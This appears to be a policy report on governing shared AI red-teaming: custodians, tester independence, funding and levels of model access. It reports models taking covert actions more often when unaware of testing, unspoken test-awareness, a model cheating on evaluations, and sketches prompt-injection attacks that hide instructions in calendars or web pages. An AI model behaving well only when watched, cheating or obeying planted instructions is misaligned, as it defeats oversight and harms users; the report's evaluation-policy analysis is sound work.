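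In one version, a nonprofit would keep the software and the published attacks where anyone can check them. A separate organisation with strong security would hold the secret attacks. Approved testers would run those attacks against the models, and a panel with no stake in the results would settle disputes.

Dividing the work this way limits how much harm one failure can do. When the White House interrupted UK AISI's early access to American models in September 2026, a joint body could have asked an American tester to run the same attacks. But every handover risks a leak or a mistake, as when Anthropic published mislabelled results from Gray Swan's tests.

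Nobody runs the full arrangement yet. Several groups run parts of it or have proposed them.

### MLCommons and AILuminate

The closest thing to a working joint body is MLCommons, an engineering consortium that began in 2018 with a set of machine-learning speed tests. It had more than 125 members by late 2024 (AIwire, 2024), including technology companies and academics. Its AILuminate benchmark grades how safely chatbots respond to requests about subjects such as violent crime and hate.

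The companies whose models might be tested helped to write MLCommons' safety benchmark. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the working group, alongside researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven and people from civil society. But insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) explains that no model gets advance access to the test prompts or to the AI judge. So a consortium can let companies help to define a hazard without showing them the prompts, as long as it keeps those prompts from its working group.

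AILuminate began with plain requests, and MLCommons has since been building a jailbreak test on top of it. The tester first sends a model ordinary hazardous requests and records how often it replies safely, then wraps the same requests in different kinds of jailbreak and measures how far that rate falls. MLCommons calls the result resilience. If a model replies safely to 95% of the plain requests and 70% of the disguised ones, it loses 25 points. A model that falls from 60% to 50% loses only 10 points but is less safe in both conditions, so readers need both scores as well as the difference.

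MLCommons keeps the attack strings secret to avoid helping criminals, and it published the early results without naming the models. It also stores results and prompts separately to avoid contaminating later tests. These are sensible rules for a shared suite. However, the early version worked only in English and used only single-message attacks, and MLCommons warned that its judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

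MLCommons intended to release a full version of its jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead released version 0.7, which set out a system for classifying attacks (MLCommons, 2026), and in June its website still listed the test as a version 0.5 draft. The consortium describes the development as "consensus-driven" in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Consensus helps competitors accept a common measure, but it is a poor way to decide how to respond to a newly discovered attack.

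### The AI Evaluator Forum

Testers have formed their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders do not sell frontier models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the founders as METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and a Princeton University project that compares AI agents.

The European AI Office has endorsed the main provisions of AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations. This makes the forum a plausible choice for deciding which testers may borrow secret attacks. But it would not be neutral, because its members would be deciding who could compete with them for work. They might set conditions that a good new firm could not afford to meet.

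A standard for testers also doesn't fund any tests. Supporters of a pooled "AI Assessment Fund" proposed in Tech Policy Press that all the frontier companies contribute, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members and the first money. A tester would then depend less on any one client, but still on the industry.

### Public red-teaming

A joint body could also let members of the public do some of the adversarial testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) argues that companies' own red teams are too similar to one another and look for the harms their employers have already defined. It proposes instead a public exercise, sponsored by a government body and run by a nonprofit, in which companies supply the models and members of the public attack them.

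The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised three such exercises in late 2024.

- In the first, run with NIST, 457 people enrolled from across the United States. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers.
- The 30 highest scorers then attacked office software from four companies at a security conference. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was any use to a red team.
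- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held the third, which looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

The second event worked partly because the first had found the people for it. Attacking skill is very uneven. In Gray Swan's November competition, about a quarter of the contestants produced all the successful attacks. An open qualifying round is a cheap way to find skilled attackers, including some whom an AI company would never have interviewed. The Singapore exercise also drew on native speakers' sense of what counts as an insult in nine places, which a central team cannot easily hire for.

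These exercises would be a good source of attacks for a shared suite, but they don't provide an organization to maintain it. Companies volunteered their products for the conference event, so a developer with something to hide could decline to take part. The government partner at that event remains unnamed, even though the exercise was public. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, report that the Singapore exercise yielded data for new benchmarks, which is the most useful step toward preserving attacks after an event.

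### A neutral hub for new attacks

In a conversation on the transcript archive SayIt, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, suggests that AI developers could report new weaknesses to a "credibly neutral entity", or a few of them, without giving away trade secrets. It would act as a trusted hub like CVE, the international programme that gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. A speaker in another transcript, from PDIS, the Taiwanese government office that Tang set up, said developers had responded positively and were willing to share their latest red-teaming results.

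*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) similarly proposed that companies send red-team results and records of their fixes to a central body, which would compare models on a common scale of risk. The plan relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, a private arrangement that covers part of Tang's idea. An outside researcher who finds a new attack still has no neutral place to report it. Tang gave NIST as an example of a possible hub, but NIST is the parent body of CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its safety findings. Chinese and European developers would also have reason to ask who else in Washington could read their reports.

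### What governments asked for in November 2026

Governments have begun to ask for shared testing without saying who should do it. On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also provides for developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It does not specify who decides when this condition is met, and it names no host or budget for the repository.

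Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It stayed open for signature, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. Without Google's or Meta's help, a repository could still hold attacks that work on their models, but it could not get early access to those models.

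On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that he wanted common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also cited a UN scientific panel's advice that countries should test models in their own languages, in which the models may be less safe. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

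Some in China are interested in sharing the work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European researchers, recommends coordinated evaluations that others can compare and review. The paper would divide responsibility according to what each organisation controls, what it knows and how well it can respond. That is a good principle for a joint attack suite, but the contributors do not speak for any government or company, and none has promised to hand over a model.

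### Antivirus testing and the NSS Labs case

Antivirus companies and the laboratories that test their products have shared a standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), since 2008. JD Supra describes its purpose as developing the first official standards for such tests. Under AMTSO's voluntary protocol, a laboratory tells the vendors in advance what it will test and how, and the vendors may comment on the plan and the results.

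Advance notice protects vendors from careless tests, because a vendor may spot that the laboratory has switched off much of the product or installed an old version. But notice also gives vendors time to prepare for the test, and they can use a right to comment to delay the release of bad results.

On 18 September 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three of its vendor members, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. NSS Labs accused them of conspiring to keep the vendors' products away from laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's testing standard. It also alleged that they had threatened to withhold business from testers who voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International. Vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO and had outvoted NSS Labs.

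AMTSO had asked for the partial protection from antitrust claims that American law gives to some standards bodies. To qualify, a body must balance the interests of its members. The US Department of Justice intervened on this narrow point. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO met the requirement, since AMTSO itself conceded that vendors were in the majority. It also warned that a high voting threshold offers no protection when one group holds most of the votes.

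Suppose a joint AI body has 20 members, 15 of them developers, and needs 70% of the votes to change a rule. That is 14 votes, so the developers can change any rule even if every tester, university and government objects.

In August 2019 the court dismissed the claims without deciding whether AMTSO qualified for protection. According to Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, the main reasons were that the standard was voluntary, that its stated purpose was to improve competition, and that having more vendors than testers did not amount to coercion. TechTarget adds that NSS Labs had failed to show how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market.

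NSS Labs had meanwhile settled a separate dispute with CrowdStrike, which was therefore no longer a defendant. NSS Labs had tested CrowdStrike's Falcon product using a copy bought through a reseller, and it now retracted the results and apologised. The settlement, covered in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, shows why vendors wanted a right to comment.

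NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October and dropped the case on 3 December, according to Wilson Sonsini, Symantec's lawyers. NSS Labs (2019) explained that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" over the past year. Law360 reported that AMTSO asked the court to make NSS Labs pay AMTSO's legal fees, arguing that the action "never should have been filed".

No court examined the evidence for collusion, because the case ended before a trial. The ruling is reassuring about the legal risk of letting vendors join a standards body, but it doesn't show that a vendor majority writes fair standards. AMTSO's voluntary status also helped its defence a great deal, and a joint AI body would lose much of that defence if a government made its tests compulsory.

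AI developers would also have more power over testers than the antivirus vendors had. NSS Labs could buy Falcon from a reseller, but testers can get an unreleased model only from its developer. If the leading developers gave early access only to testers who followed a standard they had written, testers who refused would be unable to test those developers' models before release.

A joint AI body should therefore give developers the right to comment on a test's methods and to publish their objections beside the result, but it should not let them see the secret attacks or vote on whether to publish the result. Rule changes could require a majority within each group of members, so that developers could not outvote everyone else. That would let any one group block a change, which is tolerable for rules the body revises once a year but not for everyday decisions about attacks.

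### One attack's route through a divided system

Suppose a graduate student finds a new way to hide an instruction in a shared calendar. The instruction makes AI assistants that read the calendar end their summaries with the word "marigold", and it works on products from four companies. The student reports the method to a hub like the one Tang suggested.

Staff at the hub decide within a week whether the attack is new. This may be hard if a competition like Gray Swan's has just ended and successful attacks are arriving by the thousand. The hub would need software to group near-copies before a person looked at them.

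An approved tester then takes two weeks to confirm the attack on each company's current model. One company objects that the tester used an old version. The tester should have the final word about what it observed, but it can't check the newest version unless the company provides access.

The hub tells all four companies about the problem and gives them four weeks to fix it before anyone publishes it. Three meet the deadline, but the fourth asks for three months. The dispute panel then has to choose between rushing the repair and leaving the product's users uninformed for longer. If the panel needs unanimity and one member sides with the company, it can't reach a decision. Under a default rule, the deadline would stand unless a majority of the panel extended it, and nobody with ties to the company could vote.

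The companies have seen the original attack, so it no longer belongs in a held-out set. The organisation that holds the secret attacks has its red team spend two weeks writing 20 variants, which it keeps secret. Companies could fairly complain that the organisation knows 20 ways to attack their customers and won't reveal them. That hardly matters with the harmless "marigold" instruction. But if the hidden instruction forwarded private mail, the organisation should hand over any variant that still worked after the repair and write new ones for the next test, even though that costs more.

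The nonprofit that maintains the harness also needs two weeks, to add a simulated calendar. Its engineers can work from a dummy attack, so they don't need to see the secret ones. But if they are volunteers, or their funding has run out, the work may take two months, and no other member of the joint body can make them work faster.

Finally, an auditor runs the variants in a week, and the companies have three weeks to comment. One company argues that the judge wrongly counted summaries that really were about marigolds. A second auditor rescores a sample of the stored replies, the dispute panel accepts the second auditor's count, and the hub publishes the results.

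These steps take 15 weeks if done one after another, about four weeks longer than GPT-6 Astra lasted before OpenAI replaced it. If the keeper and the software engineers work while the companies are making repairs, the total falls to 11 weeks, which is still too long. The hub could save three more weeks by publishing the score immediately, marking it as provisional, and adding the companies' comments later. A company would dislike that, especially if the judge turned out to be wrong, but its customers would have a warning while they were still using the model.

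A government could still stop the testing by telling companies not to give the tester access, as the White House did with UK AISI. The joint body could then give the job to a tester in that government's country, but this would help only if the new tester were free to send back the results. The body would need a contract guaranteeing that freedom before lending the tester any attacks, and it would need to know whether the government could override the contract.

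## Who pays, appoints and can silence the tester

Even when a contract protects a tester's freedom to publish, the tester may soften its findings because the developer can hire somebody else next year, or because it needs early access to the next model. "Independent" is therefore too vague for a custodian's rules. Five narrower questions would be more useful, and outsiders could answer most of them from accounts and contracts.

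- Where does the tester's money come from, and how much of it comes from the companies it tests?
- Who chooses the tester, and who can dismiss it?
- Who can delay, edit or block its results?
- Does the tester or its owner sell anything else to those companies, or compete with them?
- Who can cut off its access to the models?

The best evidence on the first two questions comes from factory pollution.

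### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who measures the pollution from its pipes and chimneys and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

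Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants they audited no longer hired and paid them. The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. It put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

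1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
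4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants in a band just under the limit, where backchecks found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Some auditors probably took no samples, since the usual price didn't cover the cost of sampling.

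The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back, although the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The fall shrinks to 0.11 if very high readings from a few plants under the old rules are capped, but Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

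### What AI testing could copy

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into something like the proposed AI Assessment Fund, which would pay each tester a fixed fee. The fee has to be high enough to cover thorough testing, or testers will cut corners no matter who pays them.

Backchecks would also work, and rescoring a random fifth of the stored replies would be easier than measuring smoke that has already blown away.

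However, rescoring can catch false records but not a lazy search. A red team that finds no working jailbreak may have been lenient, unlucky or not very good. An accuracy bonus could make this worse, because two lazy teams would agree perfectly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A custodian could similarly ask a developer to plant a known weakness in a copy of a model, then see which testers find it.

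Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for risks such as biological misuse. Drawing lots among three qualified firms would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But the developer would have to accept the firm drawn, and the White House accord lets each company hire its own auditor.

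AI testing also lacks penalties like Gujarat's. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once, so a truthful report of heavy pollution could be very expensive. There is no legal limit on a model's attack success rate comparable to the limits on pollution. A developer might still lose customers over an honest report, but honest reports would probably change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

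### Who owned FrontierMath

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI testers, so the evidence about them comes from individual cases. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. Only 12 of the problems are public, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and the full terms became public only after OpenAI had announced its o3 model's results.

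According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would get only the problems.

Epoch AI was independent in that it could test any company's model and publish the score. But it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly as its sponsor. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It also couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, which would have made it difficult for an outsider to double-check its work.

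Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these arrangements. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, so Epoch can't blame OpenAI for that omission.

OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't mean that it trained o3 on them. But anyone comparing o3 with a rival's model had to trust that OpenAI hadn't misused them. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked.

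Those new rules help readers decide how much to trust a score, but OpenAI remained the owner. Ownership would matter even more for an attack suite, because the sponsor could train its models against the attacks. A custodian should therefore accept a developer's money only if the developer gets no special access to the held-out set.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena ranks the models using these votes. A developer can gain an advantage by entering more versions of its model than its rivals do, even though Arena has no answer key for a sponsor to own.

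For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4, and that developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by about 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high. A rival with an equally good model and only one attempt will look worse.

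Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. Developers can use such data to train models that please Arena's voters. Arena had dropped 205 models without notice, though its official list of retired models had only 47.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's model to users less often than the big companies' models. They disclosed this, and Arena could check their counts against its own records.

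Arena replied that it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as Arena's system could handle. It also argued that new votes soon correct a lucky score. It estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points to a model's score once the model had 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would then shrink towards zero.

That addresses the problem of luck well, but not the worry that 27 attempts help a company find the version that best suits Arena's voters, because new votes from the same kind of people won't remove that advantage. Arena sees testing many versions as a way to help developers identify their best model, which is reasonable if its voters want the same things as everyone else.

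The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the data, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight models, and the two groups total 38.6%.

Arena, then called LMArena, changed its rules in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public ranking.

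Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes (Arena, 2026). Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and release the score. But developers may still test many versions privately, and Arena sends those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena now offers "a fraction of the data collected", which sounds like less than it promised in 2025.

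Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, from detailed evaluations it sells to AI developers and other companies. The revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so an unhappy developer could buy less. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

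Arena launched its first commercial product in September 2025, months after Singh and colleagues reported the unequal testing, so sales of that product can't explain it. A public ranking needs the best-known models, which gives its organisers a reason to accommodate the companies that make them, even without payment. Arena now has a financial reason as well. This makes outside access to the votes more important, though it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the rankings.

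### Unpaid testers who need permission

METR is stricter about money than most testers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use from AI companies.

METR's record still shows how much it depends on developers. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. The three without company involvement all covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which are known for publishing their weights. The other 12 covered OpenAI and Anthropic models and were partnerships with those companies.

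METR can test a closed model after its release without asking anyone, but the developer can give it much more access. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR (2026) explained that it could freely publish anything that relied only on public information. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

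The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. OpenAI evidently didn't use its veto to suppress the unflattering finding that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. But an informal understanding would be weak protection if a finding threatened an important launch, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

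METR had accepted the same review and approval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For the earlier GPT-5 report, Sato, a METR employee, publicly listed what METR had taken out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Such a list lets readers judge whether the missing material could have mattered. The terms have also improved since 2023, when METR had no right to share its findings from early work on GPT-4 and Claude with anyone outside the companies.

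A tester may also censor itself. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement. It had given participants a "silent exit option", had been slow to contest redactions, and in some cases had refrained from making an unflattering claim. The report also omitted some supporting details without marking the gaps. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and other testers may well make similar compromises without disclosing them.

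A contract for a shared attack suite could give developers less power over the tester's report. A developer might have ten working days to identify trade secrets in a draft, but no say over the success rates or the conclusions. The tester would mark every deletion, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

The contract should also guarantee access for a fixed period, whatever the tester finds. Arena removes a model from its ranking if the developer withdraws access within 30 days, which deters withdrawal because developers want to be listed. But a company at the bottom of a security ranking might want to be removed. The custodian of an attack suite should therefore keep the model's last score in the ranking and note that the developer has withdrawn access.

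No contract will completely remove a tester's incentive to soften its criticism of a developer whose next model it wants to test. A custodian with several testers could reduce that incentive by giving the next assignment to a different tester after a harsh report, provided the developer can't choose the replacement.

### How the five candidates compare

The first four rows describe conditions in December 2026. The last describes a hypothetical joint body with the safeguards proposed so far.

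| Candidate | Source of money | Appointment and dismissal | Control over publication | Commercial ties | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and nonprofits | Mixed: they can refuse company money, but grants are often short | Good: developers don't choose who runs them | Good for public models: they need nobody's approval | Good: they have no model to sell | Weak: early access depends on the developer's goodwill |
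| AI companies' red teams | Weak: the developer pays their salaries | Weak: the developer can dismiss them | Weak: the developer decides what to publish | Weak: they test their employer's own product | Strong for their own models: they work where the models are built |
| Government institutes | Good: taxpayers fund them | Mixed: politicians can replace the director | Mixed: UK AISI publishes criticism, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its safety findings | Mixed: governments want their own AI industries to succeed | Mixed: another government can interrupt access to foreign models |
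| Independent auditors | Weak: the company under audit usually pays | Weak: under the accord, each company hires its own | Mixed: the contract may let the client block findings | Mixed: a developer could buy the firm, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo | Mixed: access may end with the contract |
| Joint body | Good: a pool makes each company's payment less important | Good: it can assign testers by lot | Good: its rules can deny developers a vote on results | Mixed: some members would sell models or tests | Weak: each developer must still agree to provide its model |

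## How much of the model a tester must be able to see

A developer that provides its model for testing may still show the tester very little of it. The tester may only be able to send text to the product that customers use and read the replies. In principle, it could instead have the model's weights on its own machines, along with the company's internal test reports. The level of access hardly matters when an attack succeeds, because the result is obvious, as when an assistant forwards private mail, but the tester needs to see more to find out why an attack failed.

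### From the public API to the company's files

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts most kinds of access by depth. The example of a failed "marigold" attack, in which a web page about flowers hides an instruction to an AI assistant, shows what each kind adds.

1. A public API gives the tester what customers get. The suite can establish which attacks work on the product as sold, but not which defence stopped the others. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the sample small.
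2. With the filters off, the tester learns whether the model itself resisted. If 10% of attacks succeed against the bare model and 1% against the full product, the product is relying on its filters, and anyone who finds a way round them gets the 10%.
3. A version without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model, will attempt anything. It shows whether the attack failed because of a defence or because the model couldn't do the job. An assistant that can't work the mail program will never leak any mail, however gullible it is.
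4. Visible reasoning shows whether the assistant overlooked the planted sentence, recognised an attack or guessed that it was in a test. Only recognising the attack is good news. Summaries of the reasoning are a poor substitute: when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of them were missing from long simulated hacking runs, according to OpenAI.
5. Fine-tuning lets the tester train a copy of the model on further examples. If a little training brings back behaviour that the model used to refuse, the ability was still there. Charnock and colleagues put log-probabilities at a similar depth. These give the chance the model assigns to each possible next word. If "marigold" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, a thousand attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, but the log-probability reveals it at once.
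6. Internal activity means the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. They may show that the model took the situation for a test even though its written reasoning never mentioned one. The tester can also use gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, to search for attacks much faster than by trial and error.
7. Full weights let the tester run the model where the developer can't watch the attacks or withdraw access. They add less to the measurements than one might expect, because a developer can provide activity and gradients through an API while the weights stay on its servers.
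8. From company documents, the tester can learn which weaknesses the developer already knows about and what went into the training data. A custodian could then check whether its suite misses a known weakness, or whether the developer has trained the model on the suite's published attacks.

A tester doesn't have to get these kinds of access in order, and having plenty of one won't make up for lacking another. Charnock and colleagues point out that backdoors can be very hard to find from inputs and outputs alone, even for a tester who has the whole training set.

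### What counts as "appropriate" access in Europe

The case for giving testers more than black-box access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its internal workings. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testers can try only a few inputs, which reflect their own habits, and may misjudge what caused a reply because they don't know how the developer built the model.

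Under the EU's code of practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, propose three Access Levels to define it. These describe what a tester can see, whereas the AI Assurance Levels grade a whole audit.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Matching standard in the EU code |
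|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: API with filters on or off, helpful-only version, visible reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of internal results, description of safeguards | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed testing methods and settings | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: AL2 plus full internal activity, gradients and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus full internal reports, details of the training data and filter thresholds | "More innovative" |

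All three levels allow the tester at least 20 business days, which the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 allows more.

The match between the levels and the code is an interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Part of their reasoning is that the code requires companies to give outsiders the least protected version of a model, with its reasoning, for monitoring after release. Giving the same access before release carries similar risks and costs, they argue, so testers should probably get it then too. That seems sensible, but a company could reply that an unreleased model is a greater secret.

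They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today, but it combines kinds of access that companies have granted separately. The evidence includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities that OpenAI offered in 2023, and details of safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes in 2025. A company that has granted each of these once may still be unwilling to grant them all together for every release.

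### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value for assessing the risk of loss of control in particular. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. A deceptive model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

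The best evidence that testers can need more than ordinary API access comes from an experiment Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers deleted remarks about being in a test from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers couldn't have found this effect through an ordinary API, which doesn't let testers edit a model's reasoning.

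A model may also recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have the following:

- raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards and internal activity, as a minimum
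- "steering", which suppresses the model's internal signs of recognising a test, if the developer uses it in its own tests
- the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

The o3 experiment is strong evidence that awareness changes behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness and observed the effect. The figures for unspoken awareness are less certain because they depend on a tool that interprets internal activity, and somebody has to check that tool for errors, as they would an AI judge. Apollo Research tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That is a cautious rule for high-stakes tests, but it goes further than rates of 1% or 6% support.

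Later evidence supports the worry about written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve competition maths problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down leaves less for a tester to read. After its own tests of Astra, OpenAI also stressed the need for methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

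Apollo Research wants access to a model's internal activity to count as "state of the art", while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL3, beyond the state of the art. This matters because the EU code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so a company could treat AL3 access as optional. Apollo Research suggests settling the point in official guidelines.

Black-box access (AL1) would be enough for most of a shared attack suite. Testers can tell from a model's outputs whether a jailbreak or prompt injection worked, and they will usually learn more by using a better attacker than by examining the model's internal activity. Examining that activity is worth the trouble when a model does suspiciously well and the tester needs to know whether it recognised the attacks.

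### What a tester could leak

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside testers a model's weights, because they can't recall weights that leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Testers can leak important secrets without having the weights. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Someone who has studied the filters knows how to get past them, and a helpful-only model would help a dishonest tester plan a cyberattack.

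*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) assesses these dangers for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates most combinations of access type and risk as low, medium or high. The risks include theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the test is over.

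The ability to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safety controls. Sending ordinary queries was rated among the least dangerous, though a rival could still train an imitation on a large number of replies. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of the real cases they cite involve criminals, contractors or commercial rivals, so they are better evidence that AI companies have secrets worth stealing than that safety testers steal them.

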